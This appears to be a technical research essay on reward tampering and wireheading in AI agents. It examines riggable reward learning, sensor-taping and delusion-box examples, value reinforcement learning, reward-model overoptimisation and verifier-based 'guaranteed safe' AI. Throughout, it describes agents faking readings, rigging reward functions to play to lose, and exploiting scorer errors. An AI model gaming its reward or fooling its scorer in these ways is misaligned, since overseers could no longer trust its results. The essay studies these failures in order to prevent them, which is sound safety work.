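In the remaining case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent is then as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the choice of parent has no effect on the average. This makes the process unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In one of the four worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of "banker" after hearing it from the mother, which is only possible if "banker" is right in every world where she says it, including this one. By the same reasoning, "doctor" is right in this world too, because the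 father would say it. No $\eta$ can satisfy both, so there is no fact for the child to learn.

In their grid world, an agent in this position asks the father because he is closer, and expects a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, the agent's true expected reward is 2.45. An agent that relies only on the mother's answer walks further and gets 5.0.

A chess example shows that an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the average reward function doesn't change. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the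 swap and plays to lose.

If a learning process is riggable, an agent may choose an action that is certain to give it less reward under every reward function it might learn, because the action leads it to learn a function with higher rewards. In the example of the child who knows what each parent will say, this happens if asking the mother lowers both reward functions by 1. Asking her leads to the banker's reward function and a total of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor's and a total of 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 under the banker's function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

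Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that if a process is riggable, one can relabel its reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

They also prove that, given a rich enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. However, the counterpart can use reward functions that nobody involved wants. For the child with four equally likely worlds, its reward function in the world where both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's. The theorem therefore shows that the behaviour is consistent with learning some fact, but that fact may have nothing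 to do with what the designers meant.

Uninfluenceable learning also has a practical drawback. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

### From reward functions to hidden states

These definitions need a change before they fit an agent that infers hidden states. A good reward learner shouldn't affect, on average, which reward function it ends up with, but the tank agent is supposed to affect the tank. Its expected posterior probability that the tank is full is 0.5 if it waits and 1 if it fills the tank. A condition that required this expected probability to be the same under every policy would rule out filling the tank.

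So the standard of comparison has to move with the policy. Write $Q(z\mid h)$ for the scoring model's posterior and $P$ for the planning model. The scoring is uninfluenceable if $Q(z\mid h)=P(z\mid h)$ after every history that could occur. It is unriggable if, for every policy,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,Q(z\mid h)=P(z\mid\pi)$$

The agent may then change the average posterior only as much as it changes the state. A frozen scorer whose model does not include tape fails this test, because the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.5.

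For hidden states, the weaker condition is enough to remove the incentive to steer. If it holds, the expected score equals the expected utility even if the scorer is wrong about particular histories, because $U$ depends only on $z$ and the errors cancel out on average. The errors don't cancel for the chess player, because the value of a reward function depends on the game in which the agent applies it, and the swap gives the agent the function that suits the game.

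Armstrong and colleagues also have a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If the designers instead specify the function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, anything the agent writes is no evidence about that function. Everitt and colleagues develop the same idea by evaluating the actual states with the reward function that users would have produced under a fixed, safe policy.

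A designer could treat a scoring model the same way, by judging actual histories with the model that the learner would have fitted if the agent had followed a safe policy. The agent would then gain nothing by creating false records, because the safe policy wouldn't have created them, and it could still fill the tank. But the safe policy presumably wouldn't have taped over any sensors, so the learner might never have found out about tape. In that case, the agent could still steer the scoring model by taping over a sensor, even though it could no longer influence which model was used.

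Everitt and colleagues add that an uninfluenceable learner may still seek more information by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating its user. It may also ignore a genuine correction. An agent that learns directly by Bayes' rule will do this if it wrongly judges the correction uninformative, and a counterfactual agent will do it if nobody would have made the correction under the safe policy.

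### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach: it accepts that planning and scoring use different models, and restricts the agent to actions on which the two agree. The agent doesn't know the true utility function and treats reward as evidence about it. A distribution $B$ predicts the state $s$ that action $a$ leads to and the reward $r$ that the agent will observe there, including the effects of any tampering. A second distribution, $C$, starts from a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions and takes each reward at face value, as the true utility of the state. The value of an action is

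$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Without a restriction, this has no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. After a reward $r$, $C$ leaves only the utility functions that assign the state exactly $r$, so $V(a)$ is just the expected reward.

In the paper's chess example, the agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The first gives a lost game −1, the second gives it 1, and both give a neutral position 0. The agent thinks the first is twice as likely, so it should avoid losing. But it can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Because that reward is possible only under the second function, the agent becomes certain that losing is good and scores 1, whereas staying in the neutral position would score 0.

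The restriction is that an action must be *consistency preserving*. For every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The rigged loss fails the test because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes the test, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position.

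The proof that this works in general again depends on total expectation. Under a permitted action, $B(r\mid s)$ cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

$$C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

The expected posterior over utility functions equals the prior, and the value of the action reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$. Reward does not appear in this expression, so the agent has no incentive to fake reward. It can still learn from the reward it receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in the fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

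An agent programmed to maximise the simplified formula directly, updating $C(u)$ after each reward, would have a different goal at every step. It would try to avoid learning so that it kept its present goal in later steps. The restricted agent doesn't have this problem, because it values each outcome by what it will have learned by then.

The experiment is small, with 20 states that combine five inner states with four sensor settings (honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3, there are ten candidate utility functions, and the agent chooses its state directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out a prior over utility functions from two states it knew to be honest. Under most experimental settings, the test permitted only states with an honest sensor.

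The theorem removes the incentive to tamper, but an agent could still blind itself by accident. The paper notes that a sensor stuck at 0 can pass the test, and it does in the neutral chess position, where the honest reward is 0 anyway. (The paper's example extends this to the lost position, but its own definition rules that out because $C$ assigns zero probability to a reward of 0 there.) The paper argues that such accidents are unlikely because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

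The condition is demanding. Designers need a $C$ that matches $B$ in every honest state, and at least a few states that they know to be honest. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The equality must be exact in every state that has any chance of occurring, so if filling a tank carries a one-in-a-million risk of jamming the sensor, the agent is not permitted to fill it. A realistic environment might have no permitted actions. The paper leaves open whether the condition would still prevent tampering if the equality held only approximately, or on average over states.

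A similar test could protect a frozen scorer by permitting an action only if the planner and the scorer predict the same readings from it. After taping, the scorer predicts "full" half the time and the planner predicts it every time, so the test forbids taping. But suppose the planner has learned that the tank is full 70% of the time, while the scorer still uses 50%. After waiting, the planner predicts "full" with probability 0.66 and the scorer with probability 0.5, so the test forbids waiting too. The test leaves the agent fewer actions as the planner learns more that is missing from the scorer.

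## What does a frozen, human-specified model secure, and where does it fail?

If the scoring model is complete from the start, as it can be for chess, a planner cannot learn anything the model lacks. Designers can then also write the utility function in the model's own terms, as Hibbard points out.

Card games add hidden states. In bridge, the player in charge of a hand sees 26 cards, and her two opponents hold the other 26. If two trumps are missing, the chance that each opponent has one is 13/25, or 0.52. A program can calculate this probability by counting, without any data. But an opponent's bids are evidence about his cards, and to interpret them the program needs a model of how he bids, which the rules of bridge don't supply.

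Engineers can sometimes build a nearly complete model because they know or control the operating environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as examples, and mentions that scientists also build models by hand to simulate epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this manual approach to give the best understanding of a model's assumptions and where it applies.

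The people who write a scoring model also decide what its variables mean. In the tank's scoring model, "full" refers to the water because they specified how filling changes the water level and how the sensor responds to that level. People can also read the model and work out the score of any history before the agent runs, and that score stays the same whatever data the agent later collects or fakes.

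### Observation-utility maximisers

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described a general class of agents with this stability. An observation-utility maximiser has a fixed function $W$ that assigns a utility to every history. After the history $h_t$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a)\,W(h)$$

Unlike a reinforcement learner, the agent calculates its own utility, so it has no outside source of reward to take over. Frozen scoring is the special case in which $W(h) = u_{M_0}(h)$.

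The fixed function also gives the agent some reason to preserve it. If the agent considers replacing $W$ with a function that is easier to satisfy, it evaluates the resulting future using the present $W$, and that future usually scores poorly. Hibbard proves, under some common assumptions, that an agent able to modify its utility function would choose not to.

But the observation-utility form alone guarantees nothing about behaviour, since $W$ can reward an agent for whatever it would have done anyway. So even the agent that tapes over its sensor is an observation-utility maximiser for some $W$. Whether the agent behaves well depends on whether $W$ gives high values to the right histories, and Dewey himself proposed having the agent learn what to value.

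### How a better-informed planner uses the scorer's errors

Let $N$ be the planning model and $u_N(h)$ the score that a history would get if the agent interpreted it with $N$. The expected score of a policy under frozen scoring is then

$$\sum_z P_N(z\mid\pi)\,U(z) \;+\; \sum_h P_N(h\mid\pi)\,\bigl[u_{M_0}(h)-u_N(h)\bigr]$$

The first sum is the expected utility according to the planner. The second is the average amount by which the frozen model overrates the histories the policy produces. The agent maximises the total, so it gains as much from a unit of error as from a unit of utility.

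The agent can increase the error with tape, but it can also do so without tampering with anything. Suppose the frozen model sets the sensor's accuracy at 90% at all hours, while the planner has learned that sunlight at noon makes the sensor show "full" for every full tank and for 60% of empty ones. If the tank is full half the time, a noon reading is "full" with probability 0.8, and the expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reading at night has an expected score of 0.5. If filling the tank carries a penalty of 0.3, and so scores 0.7, the agent will leave the tank alone and check it at noon, which a rule against interfering with sensors would not prevent.

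Even when the scoring model has no overall bias, an agent that picks the plan with the highest score will tend to overrate its choice. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. With ten plans, the agent overrates its choice by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and with a thousand by about 3.2. A more capable planner can consider more plans, so it will tend to find larger errors in the same frozen model.

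### Readings that nobody foresaw

A frozen model can also fail without any help from the planner. Suppose the tank has a numerical gauge. Its designers expect a reading of about 10 from an empty tank and 90 from a full one, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. One day a short circuit produces a reading of 500. This is 49 standard deviations from the value for an empty tank and 41 from the value for a full one, so the model makes the reading absurdly unlikely in both cases. But Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods:

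$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(500-10)^2-(500-90)^2}{2\times 10^2}\right)=e^{360}$$

The model therefore becomes almost certain that the tank is full. Bayes' rule compares the model's hypotheses with one another but doesn't check whether any of them fits the data.

Designers can add a hypothesis that covers unexpected readings. For example, they could assign a one-in-a-thousand chance that the gauge is broken, in which case every reading from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely whatever the water level. A reading of 500 then makes it almost certain that the gauge is broken, and the probability that the tank is full returns to 0.5. An ordinary reading of 90 still makes it almost certain that the tank is full.

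This is an easy and useful precaution against accidents that produce strange readings, but it does little against an agent that can fake a reading of 90.

### Settling on the least wrong hypothesis

A frozen model can leave some numbers open and infer them by conditioning. This works well if one of the permitted values is right. Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches the process that produces the data. In 1966 Robert Berk showed what happens then. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, where the distance from the true distribution $p$ to a hypothesis $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

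$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time, but its designers allowed only for 90% and 60%. The divergence from the truth is 0.044 for the first hypothesis and 0.092 for the second. If the agent tests the sensor on tanks whose contents it knows, each test multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by $e^{0.047}$ on average. Starting from even, the odds typically reach about 110 to 1 after 100 tests and 12,000 to 1 after 200. The agent becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and more data makes it more certain. After a "full" reading, it will then put the probability of a full tank at 0.9 instead of 0.8.

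That error is small, and "full" keeps its intended meaning. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a worse case, in which an inferred variable no longer corresponds to what it was named after. Its example is a model that explains shoppers' choice of drink by a hidden utility function. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model leaves out temperature. When fitted to sales data, it may attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather. It may also make the inferred utilities more uncertain, or push them closer together so that random noise can account for more of the choices. The model can still predict sales well while the variable labelled "utility" is systematically wrong.

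The tank can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the scoring model has one hidden variable, "full", behind two gauges, and infers from data how each gauge responds. If frost makes both gauges stick more regularly than the water level moves them, the model may predict the readings best by using "full" to represent frost. The utility function would then reward frost rather than a full tank. Designers can prevent this by specifying how the gauges respond, but then the model can't correct their mistakes about the gauges.

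More data of the same kind does not fix misspecification. Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to the curve $y=x^2$. The best line has a slope of 1 on data between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 on data between 2 and 3. Each line may predict well within its own range but will not predict well far outside it. An agent that plans creatively is likely to move the world outside the range its designers had data for.

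Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred variable by whether it supports good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. He admits that it is less clear how to train for this, since nobody observes the hypothetical cases. One reader replied that a sufficiently capable Bayesian learner would try other kinds of curve until one fit. That may be true, but the learner would have to be able to add new hypotheses, which it can't do if its model is frozen.

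### Evidence from reward models

The best measurements of how a frozen scorer performs when a system optimises against it come from reward models. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses, to predict which responses people will prefer. They then freeze it and train a language model to score well on it. Like a frozen scoring model, it is a fixed, imperfect scorer that another system optimises against, but it is only an analogue. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and it need not compute a posterior over hidden states. People also supply its training data instead of writing the model themselves.

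Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

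They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far optimisation had gone by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

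where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. Both curves rise and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling does best at half the distance at which the whole gain disappears, and reinforcement learning at about 37% of it. The proxy score goes on rising after the gold score has begun to fall, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

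Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted results well when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

They attribute the effect to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy's score, which optimisation selects for along with quality. Under their simplest assumptions, this noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy predicts but never turns it into a loss. The second is error on responses unlike those in the training data, which they think causes most of the fall. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

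Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and retrained the proxy $k$ times during optimisation. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d\ln k$. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from keeping the proxy fixed while the responses change.

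Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A curve quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for overoptimisation is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula.

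Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a proxy can withstand when trained on more data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each proxy, they recorded the gold score at which further optimisation stopped helping.

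This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and doubling it from the same starting point would take about 130 billion comparisons. Their mathematical model explains why. It treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and bounds the possible gain by

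$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation cannot raise the bound, and with an imperfect proxy it may do harm.

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it distinguishes less well between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explains 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explains 99.0%, and with noisy labels $\ln M$ fits slightly better. Neither this experiment nor the one by Gao and colleagues used people as the final standard. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers may choose a response that only appears to do what they want, which adds an error that the gold model can't reveal. They also considered their systems too weak to manipulate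 the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for systems that can.

### Does more capability make it worse?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the fall after the peak can end in disaster. They study an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Because an outcome can be a whole sequence of observations, their argument covers many frozen scorers.

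They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best result that a policy can achieve without information about the environment or about what people want. A robot with random controls, for instance, falls over and lies there. The second is the best result from an agent that understands the environment perfectly but optimises a goal unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the world to suit some arbitrary pattern in its camera images. The second result can be far worse than the first.

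Under the conditions Marklund and colleagues set out, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. A message of $k$ bits can convey at most $k$ bits of information about those preferences, however cleverly the agent uses it. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. This agrees with the reward-model curves, where a moderate amount of optimisation did better than none or too much.

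How far the argument applies depends on the gap between the baselines. In chess against a good opponent there is hardly any gap, because an agent will lose whether it moves at random or pursues an arbitrary pattern of pieces. The gap is much wider for an agent that runs an electricity grid, which could do much more damage by pursuing the wrong goal competently than by doing nothing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

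Dalrymple and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for using a model that people can check. Their "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple worked on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme aimed to put them into practice.

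The specification can refer to hidden states, so the world model has much the same role as a frozen scoring model. But the verifier can check a plan before the AI carries it out. It uses the world model to predict which states the plan will lead to, whereas a frozen scorer infers which states probably produced the readings it received. For example, a world model that leaves out tape predicts that taping the sensor will leave the tank full with probability 0.5, the same as waiting. If the specification requires a probability of at least 0.95, the verifier rejects the plan, and later readings can't change that result.

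Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely. Once the system has done so, it gains nothing by going further, whereas an agent that maximises a score always has a reason to seek a higher one.

Mistakes in the world model's predictions remain dangerous. If the world model lists a drain valve as an inlet, the verifier will approve a plan to fill the tank by opening that valve. An AI that also tries to save money may choose this plan because the valve is cheaper to run than the pump, even if its own model correctly lists the valve as a drain.

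The quality of the world model is therefore crucial. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, though machine learning may have helped produce it. Level 4 is a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would be incomplete, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws alone.

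Where experts are unsure how something will behave, the model can include several possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe under every one of them. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues add monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If the assumptions fail, a backup system with weaker assumptions takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety rules.

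### Can an audited model cover the open world?

One objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. They calculate that if a plan is provably safe in the model, and the model goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the plan is safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

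This guarantee can weaken quickly over time. If a system acts once a second and its model goes wrong at most once in a million steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong prediction needn't cause harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such an AI can exist, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is unpredictable in principle. It is weaker as a defence of human auditing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

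Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over testing, which assumes that test situations resemble those in use. But people may still be unable to write down all the assumptions they need.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They say that engineers may be unable to build accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and that machine learning must then help to produce the model. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing what people might do without predicting which of these things they will do. An auditor can read such a list, but it has to include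 whatever a person might do after talking to a persuasive AI, and the verifier can approve only plans that are safe in every case on it.

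## What happens when utility is read off the agent's own learned model?

Engineers who can't write down an adequate model of the open world can instead define utility over the hidden states of a model the agent learns. Hibbard proposed this in 2012 to keep agents out of the delusion box. The designers have to describe what they value before the model exists, without knowing what it will look like.

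### The most probable program

Hibbard's agent represents its environment as a program that can make random choices. After the history $h$, it adopts the program

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q\; P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a longer program has to make up for its length by predicting better. Suppose a sensor shows "full" 80% of the time. Program A treats each reading as a coin toss. Program B is ten bits longer and gives "full" a probability of 0.8. B gains about 0.28 bits on A with each reading, so it typically overtakes A after about 36 readings, and the agent then switches from one program to the other all at once.

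As Hibbard admits, no known algorithm finds the best program in general. A practical agent would search a limited set, such as programs no longer than the history, and accept a good one.

In this design the hidden states are the internal states of the learned program, so the utility function has to refer to that program's variables. Since designers can't name these in advance, they write a specification, which might be text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. A matching procedure then looks for a structure in the program that fits the specification. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The procedure has to find John Smith in the model and then the variable for his health. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning, which may produce a structure that does.

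Hibbard assumes that a matching procedure exists and that designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that fit. He doesn't claim that the approach works in every possible environment.

### Three hidden bits

His first example has an environment of three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change as follows:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\ \text{ (with probability 0.99)},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

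The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. In the remaining 1% of steps, $s$ takes the opposite value. Without these errors, the bits either stay at zero or repeat a cycle of seven configurations.

The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. It can switch on a delusion box that replaces both readings with values it chooses. It also picks a bit $a$ at every step and earns 1 if $a$ equals the current $r$. None of its actions affects the three environment bits.

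The designers specify $r$ only as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. During a training period, the agent pursues a different utility function that makes it learn the environment. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the true program. Two bits have only four configurations, which is too few for a cycle of seven. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off, the cycle has usually continued in the meantime, so the count must be stored somewhere other than the readings. Hibbard also wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

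Once the agent has learned the true program, the specification matches $r$, and the agent leaves the box off because it needs its readings to work out $r$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says the agent will be right 99% of the time. By Hibbard's equations it should always be right, because $r$ is the value that $s$ had one step earlier, which the agent saw. If it switches the box on for one step, it has to infer the missing value from earlier ones and will be right 99% of the time. If it leaves the box on, the errors build up, and it could guess the seventieth missing value with about 72% accuracy and the 350th with about 51%, barely better than chance.

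The specification identifies the right variable here only because the agent prefers short programs. A second program could store the opposite of $r$ and adjust the other rules to fit. It would be a few symbols longer but predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data could favor the first program over it. The reversed variable would also be the only one the agent doesn't observe, so it would fit the specification equally well. An agent that learned this program would choose the wrong $a$ at every step while scoring perfectly according to its own model.

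In the second example, the agent can directly see a bit $s$, which the environment redraws at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 if its previous action equals the present value of $s$, so it has to predict $s$ one step ahead. It can do this on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on, it guesses at every step and averages 0.5.

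### When do sharper beliefs pay?

Hibbard argues from these examples that, in general, an agent must sharpen its probabilities for hidden states to maximise a model-based utility function, and that it must keep observing to sharpen them.

But both examples reward the agent for matching its action to a hidden variable. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to $r=1$, its best action earns $\max(p,1-p)$ on average, which rises as $p$ moves away from one half. If the utility in the first example were instead 1 whenever $r$ is 1, whatever the agent does, the agent would no longer have a decision that depends on $r$. Over the long run $r$ is 1 half the time, so the agent would expect 0.5 per step whether it watched the bits or fed itself a constant picture. Delusion therefore wouldn't lower its expected utility, though by the argument from total expectation it still couldn't raise it.

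Even in the second example, the agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the environment redraws $s$. It can switch the box on for the other three steps and still average 0.875.

Hibbard concedes that observation loses its value in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because the agent can then predict everything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that our universe is fundamentally random, so agents will always have something left to observe. But the altered version of the first example is just as random as the original. Randomness gives the agent a reason to keep observing only if it affects a decision the agent has yet to make. This is probably the case most of the time in most practical tasks, but not after the agent has made its last decision.

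### Which history supplies the model?

Hibbard's 2012 paper doesn't specify whether the agent scores future histories with its present model or with the one it would learn from them. His proof for the three-bit example begins after the agent has learned the true program, and it uses that program for both prediction and scoring. The choice of model makes no visible difference in his examples, because the history records every use of the box and a good model of the history accounts for those uses. The difference appears when an action can mislead the learner.

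*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* has the agent score outcomes with its current model, but it also says that the agent should relearn this model from the latest history periodically, perhaps at every step. The agent therefore plans to maximize a utility function that it will soon replace.

Hibbard's proof that an agent would choose to keep its utility function doesn't cover this relearning. An agent can't discover that a new model is more accurate by forecasting with its old one, since the forecast assumes the old model is correct. It has to look back at its history instead. Hibbard therefore makes relearning part of the agent's definition rather than an action it chooses to increase utility. He recognises the danger of the agent calculating that it can best serve its present utility function by removing the updates from its definition.

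### A single best guess

The function $\lambda$ keeps one program and discards the others. Hibbard's reason is that a single program that makes random choices can describe a random environment. But this program can't represent the agent's uncertainty about whether it has chosen the right program.

Suppose two programs fit the history of the tank. The first has a weight of 0.6 and gives the tank a 0.9 chance of being full. The second has a weight of 0.4 and gives it a 0.1 chance. The best guess is the first program, so it gives a 0.9 chance that the tank is full. A weighted mixture of the two gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The agent can leave the tank alone, fill it for a penalty of 0.2, or first run a test that reveals which program is right. The table gives the expected score of each option.

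| Model used for planning and scoring | Leave the tank | Fill the tank | Test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture for both | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Best guess for both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mixture for planning, best guess after the history for scoring | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

The agent that uses the mixture throughout would give up as much as 0.06 in utility for the test, because it could then choose to fill the tank only if the second program turned out to be right.

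The agent that uses its best guess throughout, as Hibbard's does, is certain that the test will confirm the first program. It is therefore indifferent to a free test and wouldn't give up anything to run one. If it doesn't run the test, it leaves the tank alone, although the mixture gives a 42% chance that the tank is empty.

The agent in the last row knows that the test could have either result, but it takes its score from whichever program leads at the end. It avoids the test even if running it carries no penalty. If it also had no way to fill the tank, testing would lower its expected score from 0.9 to 0.58.

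Hibbard uses the training utility function to make up for the missing curiosity. The agent can pursue it for an initial period, or alternate between it and the main function, perhaps according to how accurate its predictions have been. This gives the agent a reason to explore even when no particular decision depends on the result, whereas the test in the example is valuable only because the agent has to decide about the tank.

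### Belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues study a more general version of Hibbard's idea. Their reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. A belief state is any internal summary of the history that the agent uses to predict future observations. It may be a list of probabilities, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which processes observations one after another. At time $t$ the agent chooses the policy that maximises

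$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i>t} R_t(B_i)\;\middle|\;B_t, M_t,\pi\right]$$

where $B_i$ is the belief state at time $i$, and $R_t$ and $M_t$ are the reward function and predictive model that the agent has now. The present model produces all of these belief states, so this too is current-model scoring.

Retraining the agent's model can change what the agent pursues, even if the reward function stays the same. Two models may store the same belief in opposite orders, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the reward is the first number, which is initially the probability that some boxes are inside a room. The agent carries the boxes in. A round of training then reverses the order, so the first number becomes the probability that the boxes are outside, and the agent carries them out again, although nothing else in the world has changed.

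Reading utility off the agent's own learned model can make the agent time-inconsistent, meaning that its later choices serve a different objective from its earlier ones. The agent can cause this by tampering with its model, but ordinary training can cause it too.

### Agents that foresee a change of model

An agent can respond to time-inconsistency either by taking into account that it will make its later choices using later models, or by planning as if it will use its present model for all of them.

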